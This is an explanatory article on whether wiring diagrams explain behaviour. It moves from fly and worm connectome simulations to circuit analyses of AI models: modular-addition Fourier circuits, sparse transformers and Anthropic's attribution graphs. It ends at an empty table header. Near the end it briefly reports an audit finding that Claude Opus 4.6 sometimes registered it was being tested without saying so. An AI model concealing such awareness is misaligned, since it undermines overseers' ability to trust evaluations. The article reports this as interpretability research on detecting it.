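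Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, and only seven met all the criteria set in advance. One of the seven contains DNa02, one of the best-known steering neurons, and passed because it drove the legs more strongly on its own side. In the simulated body, this turned the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly would turn towards it, yet the simulated fly could still find nearly every odour. In tests without the simulated body, an odour activated about 68% of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers weakened one class of synapse.

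The result of a comparison with scrambled wiring also depends on how the wiring is scrambled. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026), randomised networks at first did better than a simplified fly connectome. Randomising had given them an unfair advantage by creating shortcuts from sensory neurons to motor neurons. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) found that the fly's visual wiring did slightly better than random wiring of the same total length, but networks without such biological limits could be more accurate.

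The properties of the neurons also matter. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) compared real and shuffled fly circuits under many plausible assumptions about properties that nobody has measured. In the fly's compass, the real wiring held a memory better under every assumption. In the mushroom body, the real wiring was better under 42% of the assumptions, the shuffled wiring was better under 7%, and neither was clearly better under the rest.

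Even if a network with the animal's real wiring outperforms one with scrambled wiring in a fair comparison, this shows only that the real wiring is good for that task, which may not be something the animal does. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), for example, a network with the fly's wiring learned tasks that people designed.

Lesions can distinguish models that behave identically. In the two-neuron leg example, silencing P changes the command to −*a* + *v* with one wiring and to *a* + *v* with the other. An experimenter who knew what happens to a real leg after the same lesion could reject at least one of the models. This test works only if P stands for a particular neuron in the animal. In the sphinx, no worm neuron stands for any neuron in the fly, so a lesion in the model has no equivalent in a real fly to compare it with.

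### Experiments that only a simulation allows

Supporters of simulated brains can fairly reply that a faithful simulation would let researchers perform any experiment they liked. They could silence each pair of neurons in turn, record from all the others, and start again each time with an undamaged animal. *ApproxBrain* (2026) describes the brain as having become "an object we can computationally interrogate". Andregg puts understanding the brain and treating disease first among the benefits of emulation. Eon Systems suggests that its simulated fly could help predict what particular output neurons do.

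Brunton and colleagues don't dispute this. They write that models can be powerful even with imperfect parts if they make predictions biologists can test, and their own group found its candidate for the walking circuit by deleting neurons in a simulation. But they object to treating lifelike movement as a substitute for those tests. Even ten thousand experiments on the sphinx would describe only the simulation, not a real animal.

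A faithful simulation would remove that problem, but someone would still have to decide which experiments to run and work out what the results mean. *ApproxBrain* gives an example. A researcher who knows every connection still doesn't know which group of neurons is enough to produce a given computation, or how many other groups would do equally well. Jonas and Kording had a perfect chip simulator and still had to do the same kind of work.

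### AI models need no simulation

A copy of an AI model on another computer is the same system as the original, because the weights and the program that runs them are the model. Given the same input and the same random choices, it will produce the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Unlike a simulation of an animal, it needs no added body and no guesses about unmeasured chemistry. Researchers can also change any activation partway through and let the calculation continue.

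Worm researchers would need years of measurements to build a realistic simulation, but AI researchers have a model they can run as soon as training ends. By running it, they can see what it does with one input, but not which features the output depended on or what the model will do with an input nobody has tried.

Researchers can't test a language model on every possible input, as an engineer can with a small adder. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, and if its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts only 20 tokens long. To predict its behaviour on more than a tiny fraction of these, researchers need an account of how it works that applies to prompts they haven't run.

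## Small AI models whose algorithms have been worked out

For a few small networks, researchers have found an explanation that also applies to inputs they never ran. They already had full access to the weights, so the obstacle is "not opacity, but complexity", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) puts it. The best-known case is a network that does addition.

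### Adding by turning a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network has about 227,000 weights. It receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50.

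The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those but got most of the other pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly began to answer nearly all of the other pairs correctly. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and the researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

Nothing in the list of weights looked like addition. The first clue came early in the project, when Tom Lieberum found that activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased, so the researchers applied a Fourier transform, which describes a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the weights that represent the input numbers, and the later parts of the network used only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

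Waves are useful here because modular addition works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because a full turn of the hand changes nothing. If each number is an angle on a circle, adding the angles adds the numbers and discards the full turns automatically. At frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and a standard identity combines them:

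cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number turns the angle by about 44.6°. After removing full turns, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. The right-hand side is then 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786. The correct answer, 17, is at 38.2°, whose cosine is also 0.786.

To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate *c* a score based on cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers come very close. Eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn, so 25 scores nearly as well as 17 at frequency 14. Adding up the scores from all five frequencies separates them (the table gives each frequency equal weight for simplicity):

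| Frequency | Score for 17 (correct) | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by looking for the identity in the network. At frequency 14, one combination of the network's units was roughly 44.6 cos *wa* cos *wb* − 43.6 sin *wa* sin *wb*. The two multipliers are nearly equal, as the identity requires.

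The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the network's output made its errors much larger, while removing any of the others did no harm. When the researchers removed everything except the five, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70%. They also split the activity of its 512 main units into the ten patterns that the explanation requires (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) and a remainder. Keeping only the ten patterns halved the loss, while keeping only the remainder made the network do worse than random guessing.

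The account also explained the grokking. The team followed the five frequencies through training and found that the circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the network did well on new pairs. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit. But the researchers could not have predicted when the improvement would happen.

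They knew exactly what task the network performed, and mathematicians had long known how circles relate to modular addition. Jonas and Kording chose not to use this kind of knowledge when they studied the chip. Even with it, the analysis of the network took a great deal of manual work. The same idea has since been useful for a diffusion model that does modular addition with images, in which *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and trigonometric identities. But Fourier transforms are specific to this task, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out, so a researcher would need another idea to explain how a network closes brackets.

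### The clock and the pizza

Other networks seemed to do modular addition differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They found a second procedure, which they called the Pizza, and used the name Clock for the one Nanda's team had described.

A Pizza network finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4 after removing a full turn. Both midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 4, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

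This weakness makes the two procedures distinguishable from outside. Their scores for a candidate answer are

Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor shrinks as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle, so a Pizza network should favour the correct answer less strongly for such pairs. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network whose attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input, they had fixed in advance, but not in a network with ordinary attention. When they reduced the first network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75%. Using several circles compensates for the weakness, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

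Only 34% of the one-layer networks that mastered the task arranged the numbers in circles. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the paper left mostly unexplained. Many different circuits can produce a crab's pyloric rhythm, and networks trained to add apparently show the same degeneracy.

Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are the same procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes each frequency as narrowing the answer to a set of candidates. At frequency 14 in the table, 17 and 25 belong to the same set, and the other frequencies rule out 25. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. McCracken and colleagues also predicted and confirmed that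 the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then analysed the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong's team had published. They grouped together all the units with the same frequency and found that the inputs to these units formed nearly identical filled discs in both networks. Adding points on a circle, as the Pizza does, produces a filled disc. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

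If they are right, the original account was right about the circles, the frequencies and the final scores but wrong about a step in the middle. The network would add points and its main units would do the rest, whereas in the original account it multiplies cosines and sines before the signal reaches those units. The 2023 ablations mostly tested the frequencies and the final scores, which fit either account. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed a related explanation, in which networks use one procedure for a wider family of tasks, including combining permutations. But according to McCracken and colleagues, other researchers later examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

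### Many explanations for one network

These disputes involved only a handful of explanations that people had thought of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead chose a network small enough that they could search for every explanation of a certain type. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It computed whether exactly one input was on, which a single two-input unit can't do.

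They first listed the possible circuits, meaning parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output, and ran each one on its own. Eighty-five computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the recorded activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

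A hypothetical network with inputs A and B and two middle units shows how one circuit can be interpreted in two ways. Unit P computes A + B. Unit Q computes 2A + 2B − 1, or zero if that is negative. The network's output is 3P − 2Q.

| A | B | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Two readings fit every row. In the first, P counts as "on" at 1 or more and Q counts as on only at 3, so P is OR, Q is AND, and the output is on when P is on and Q is off. In the second, P counts as on only at 2 and Q counts as on at 1 or more, so P is AND, Q is OR, and the output is on when Q is on and P is off.

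An intervention can distinguish the two readings. Setting P to 2 and Q to 1, a combination that never occurs naturally, gives an output of 4, which is on. Only the first reading predicts this. Méloux and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter test. They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units where swapping in activations from another input had the same effect as changing the matching value in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

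As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the same algorithm in a different part of the network counts as a separate explanation. The task is also easy to satisfy, since it has only four combinations of inputs, apart from some added noise, while an explanation of the addition network has to fit 12,769 pairs. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, with no clear further drop beyond four functions. They acknowledge that the problem might disappear in large language models,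 but think anyone who expects this should show why.

They also ask whether a single explanation is necessary. Several explanations may be equally good for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But matching a network's behaviour isn't enough to establish which algorithm it uses, and even some intervention tests are too weak. Knowing the algorithm doesn't determine the weights either. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) shows that whole regions of weight settings can compute the same logical function exactly.

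### Models trained to have few connections

Unlike the researchers discussed so far, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the training itself to make the resulting models easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

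The team wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance at a fixed level. One task is to end a piece of quoted text in Python with the same mark that began it, either a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. Early in the model, one unit responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind.
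2. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head looks back to the place where the first unit was active and copies the value of the second.
4. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

Across the tasks, models kept working when the researchers fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value, but did badly when only the circuit was removed. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Interpreting one still took a researcher roughly a day, and some of its nodes also responded to other things in ordinary code.

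A second circuit provided better evidence because it could be used to predict the model's mistakes. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, then closes a list with two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold and one if it doesn't. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside another list has two open brackets, so after ten tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. After 20 tokens the average is only 0.1, so it wrongly writes one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model write two closing brackets when only one is needed.

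Both tricks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them on the model. The explanation therefore passes the test of predicting behaviour in new conditions. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which the team had not analysed, and this suggests that ordinary models may use a similar method.

For a model of a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights can have both smaller circuits and better predictions. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to build a leading model this way. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse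 model and translated the change, the ordinary model became more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

The method has become more useful since then, but not much more efficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) also used sparse models, and its title is a reason for caution about any single circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes keeping models readable as difficult beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the billions in large language models.

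### A network with 432 weights

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, released a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that the largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights, but did not succeed.

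ARC's unusually strict standard requires an explanation to let someone work out a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by running it on random examples. The smallest network ARC describes in detail has ten weights and picks the smaller of two numbers. ARC's researchers showed that this network compares the numbers almost exactly, with an imbalance of about one part in 2,048 in some cases. From this they calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

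The 432-weight network reads ten numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second largest, with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 units do. One of them tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. They extended this idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand, which is 99% accurate. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to those in their own version, so the handmade network did not show them how the trained one does the task.

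The addition network has about 500 times as many weights, yet five frequencies and a few identities describe most of what it does. The comparison is not quite fair, because ARC doubts that the field can yet fully understand even ARC's own small networks by this standard, and Nanda's team did not try to meet it. Still, complete access to the weights helped the researchers understand the addition network because it had learned a compact method and they recognised the mathematics behind it. A program can sometimes recognise a network's method instead. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built one that converts small trained networks into Python code, and it solved 32 of 62 simple tasks.

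Large language models can easily do the tasks in ARC's collection, and many others for which nobody knows a compact method. Gao's team hopes that small and large models share recurring circuits, so that studying the small ones would show researchers what to look for in the large ones. The team also accepts that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

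## Circuit graphs of large language models

Anthropic researchers have traced circuits in a large language model that was not trained to be easy to interpret, and they described the work in two papers published in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explained the method in *Circuit Tracing* and tested it, mainly on a small 18-layer research model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, and compared it to making a "wiring diagram" of a brain.

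### A replacement model with readable parts

Between the attention steps of a transformer, banks of simple units process each position in the text separately. These units are the obvious nodes for a graph, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

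Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the units using features. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder's estimate of the units' output at layer *n* is

*ŷ*ₙ = *W*₁→ₙ *a*₁ + *W*₂→ₙ *a*₂ + … + *W*ₙ→ₙ *a*ₙ

where *a*₁ lists the activations of the features at layer 1, and *W*₁→ₙ contains the strengths with which they contribute to layer *n*. Training reduces the difference between the estimate and the real output, and also penalises the transcoder for having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active on a typical token.

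Replacing the units with the transcoder produces a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident. Small errors at each layer also add up as the replacement model runs.

To get closer to the original, the researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and some scaling factors, and hold these fixed. Then they add an error term at each layer and position. The local model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the error terms absorb everything the transcoder failed to capture. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the match does not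 extend to other inputs, since each input has its own errors.

### From a prompt to a graph

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the error terms. The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

*A*ₛ→ₜ = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛ→ₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source and *w*ₛ→ₜ is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 2. A "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 2. A "say a capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and an error term contributes 0.3. The total is 3.5, so the feature is active. Without "Texas" the total would be 1.5, and it would be inactive.

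These contributions are the connections in an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so a program prunes the graph. It estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of that influence, then prunes the connections in a similar way. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one connection in 500.

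The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers label the features by reading passages that activate them, and group features that do the same job on the prompt. For example, when the 18-layer model completed an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one.

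### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or identified the state first.

In the graph, a group of "Dallas" features activates a group of "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then both promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly. The researchers concluded that Haiku uses the two-step route and this shortcut at the same time.

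They tested this by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

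This last result is strong evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. The researchers had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. The explanation is short and correctly predicts the results of interventions. *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

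But these interventions test the graph only roughly. The researchers changed whole groups of features, and often had to push them to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect. They also kept attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues point out that some of the effects were almost certain to match the graph, because the intervention method forces one feature's direct effect on the next. The useful evidence comes from effects later in the chain, especially on the model's answer.

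### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that transcoders make errors. The largest transcoders had a reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues used two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the output back to the prompt. A representative graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

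The second score is lower because errors accumulate across steps. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and that feature gets 80% of its own input from the prompt and 20% from another error term. Completeness is 0.8, but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the influence on the output comes from the prompt.

Some prompts produce graphs that are much harder to interpret. In one case, a user scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

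The graphs also leave out computations that a model does through attention, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph connected the answer "B" to option B in the question, but did not show how Haiku had picked out 1945, because it had done so through attention. In July 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and to add these explanations to the graphs.

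The graphs also show only active features, although a feature may matter because something has suppressed it. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph of a Michael Jordan prompt alone would not have shown the suppressed features.

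A more basic worry is that the replacement model may produce the right activations through the wrong mechanism. Suppose two signals always occur together in ordinary text, and the original model uses the first while the replacement uses the second. Their outputs will agree until someone suppresses one of the signals. Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by ablating features one at a time on 20 prompts. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

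They also made the same changes in the 18-layer model and its local replacement. The effects in the two models were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore a more reliable guide to a feature's immediate effects than to a long chain of effects.

### One prompt or every prompt

Better transcoders might eliminate the error terms, and a method that included attention and inactive features might fill the other gaps. The resulting graph would be complete, but only for one prompt. The researchers had to make a second graph to learn how Haiku handles Oakland, and they would need more to find out how far the two-step route extends beyond American states.

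A graph of the whole model would show the connections between all its features, with strengths that hold for every input. Ameisen and colleagues call this graph the "connectome" of the replacement model, and add that the original model may not use the same algorithms. With 30 million features, there are up to 450 trillion pairs.

Part of each connection is the same on every prompt. A feature affects later ones by adding a pattern to a set of activations that all the layers share, and each later feature responds to its own pattern. The overlap between what *s* writes and what *t* reads is called a virtual weight:

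*V*ₛ→ₜ = (sum of what *s* writes before *t*'s layer) · (what *t* reads)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Virtual weights leave out effects that travel through attention, which change with the prompt, so even a full list of virtual weights would not be enough to run the model.

Ameisen and colleagues had the most success with virtual weights on a narrow task, addition. They gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked only at features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections among these features made sense. Features for particular final digits feed "lookup" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. Other features estimate the rough size of the answer. For 36 + 59, one route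 indicates a number ending in 5 and another indicates a number near 92, which together give 95.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

Studying addition also exposed mistakes in the labels. The researchers had relied on examples from ordinary text and labeled a feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label because they could check the feature on every sum. They can't check every case for a feature about harmful requests, for example, and they suspect that their labels for such features combine many different roles.

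### Interference weights

Outside narrow tasks like addition, the largest virtual weights are often baffling. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games, and many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games. They suspected that these were interference weights, which are connections that are present in the model's weights but play no useful part in what it does.

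A small example shows where such weights come from. Suppose five features have to send signals to five later features, one each, but the model has only two numbers to carry them. It can treat the two numbers as a point on a plane and give each pair of features its own direction, 72° from the next. The virtual weight between any two features is then the cosine of the angle between their directions:

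| Angle between the directions | Virtual weight | Number of connections |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 5 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 10 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 10 |

If the later features have a threshold of 0.5 and only one earlier feature is active at a time, each signal activates the right target and no other. The other 20 of the model's 25 connections have no effect. But ten of those are strongly inhibitory, and someone reading the list of weights might try to explain them.

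Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid meaningless connections between features. A graph for one prompt includes only the features active on that prompt, so most of these connections never appear.

Filtering the virtual weights by how often features are active together is another way to remove interference. Ameisen and colleagues tried the adjustment

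adjusted weight = *V*ₛ→ₜ × (average of *a*ₛ*a*ₜ) / (average of *a*ₜ)

with the averages taken over a large amount of text. In the five-feature example, this sets all 20 useless weights to zero, because the features they connect are never active together. The games feature's strongest connections also made more sense after the adjustment. Unfortunately, a connection that always prevents its target from becoming active would get a weight of zero too, even though it matters a great deal.

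Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the problem in a trained language model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. For example, the model correctly completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the model's predictions on that text worse.

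The 2.9 million weights became about 331 million virtual weights when written out as connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each virtual weight affected the output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of 3.33 at the end of training, but still left about 99 million to read. When they kept only 1%, roughly the number of weights in the original model, the model performed much worse.

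Turner and colleagues could not remove many more virtual weights without losing useful connections, because nearly half the weights in a random sample improved the model's predictions on average. But they estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights, about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit. That is still almost three times as many weights as the model started with. They conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading circuits that hold across all inputs, and suspect that so many connections remain because the features are the wrong units.

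### Different features, different graphs

The nodes of a circuit graph depend on how researchers trained the transcoder, whereas biologists agree on what a neuron is, even if they dispute whether a particular synapse exists. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word appears. Transcoders with more features split the concept more finely, while smaller ones captured less of the model's computation.

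The type of transcoder also changes the graph. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The simpler graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another there, as they do in the layer-by-layer graph.

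To test how stable the features are, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained two transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. The two differed only in their random starting values. Each had a million features, but only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. Nearly half of those closely resembled a single unit of the original model, although transcoder features are supposed to improve on such units.

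The two researchers also compared how small changes in a layer's input affected the outputs of the transcoder and the original units. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, existing transcoders for Gemma scored about 0.3. The features that resembled single units scored about the same on their own, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05. A replacement model that used only the most active original units and a trained correction also matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did.

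The original units are not clearly better than the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that responded to particular two-word phrases. Of the 1,500 phrases they tried, they found such features in the transcoder for about three-quarters, but among the units for almost none. They are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases separately.

Their main results concern transcoders trained on single layers, so they don't directly discredit Anthropic's graphs. A preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders suggested that the connections across layers may not reflect the original computation either. The Dallas circuit is better supported than most, because interventions changed Haiku's answers as predicted and other researchers found a similar circuit in a different model.

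### Circuit tracing in 2026

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to label and group the features in graphs of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. This cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph, whereas a researcher can take one or two hours to do it by hand. Their program found the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing the features it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

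They then used the program to search 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia for anything surprising. In one, the sentence described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model completed it with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence did not mention water, and the model went on to name the Flathead River. But the program's labels were too coarse to capture how the model does arithmetic, and only two of the ten graphs it selected for human review proved interesting.

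Progress on faithfulness is harder to judge. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a replacement model that chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time, but the original had 0.6 billion weights and the prompts came from a narrow set of tasks. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still put the figure for varied text at about 50%. Anthropic's researchers are also looking for practical uses of the connections between features. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report early results in which a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour.

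Anthropic also studies its newer and larger models with methods that read a model's internal states without drawing a graph. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes two from mid-2026. One translates activations into ordinary sentences. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so. The other, the Jacobian lens, identifies a small set of concepts that a model can put into words and uses in multi-step reasoning. Both methods can reveal an intermediate step such as "Texas", but finding out what produced that step still requires tracing the connections.

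## How far the brain and chip cases apply to AI models

Some researchers cite the worm and the chip as reasons to doubt that circuit graphs will make AI models understandable. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) mentions that a full map of the worm's neurons and connections was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces behaviour. *The Giant Hippocampus* treats the 6502 chip as the clearest demonstration that a complete wiring diagram does not reveal what a system computes. The other cases are more mixed. The table compares all eight cases by the four tests described earlier: predicting behaviour in new conditions, predicting the effect of an intervention, repairing or rebuilding a part, and giving a short account.

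| Case | What researchers had | What they lacked | Tests passed | Where any understanding came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
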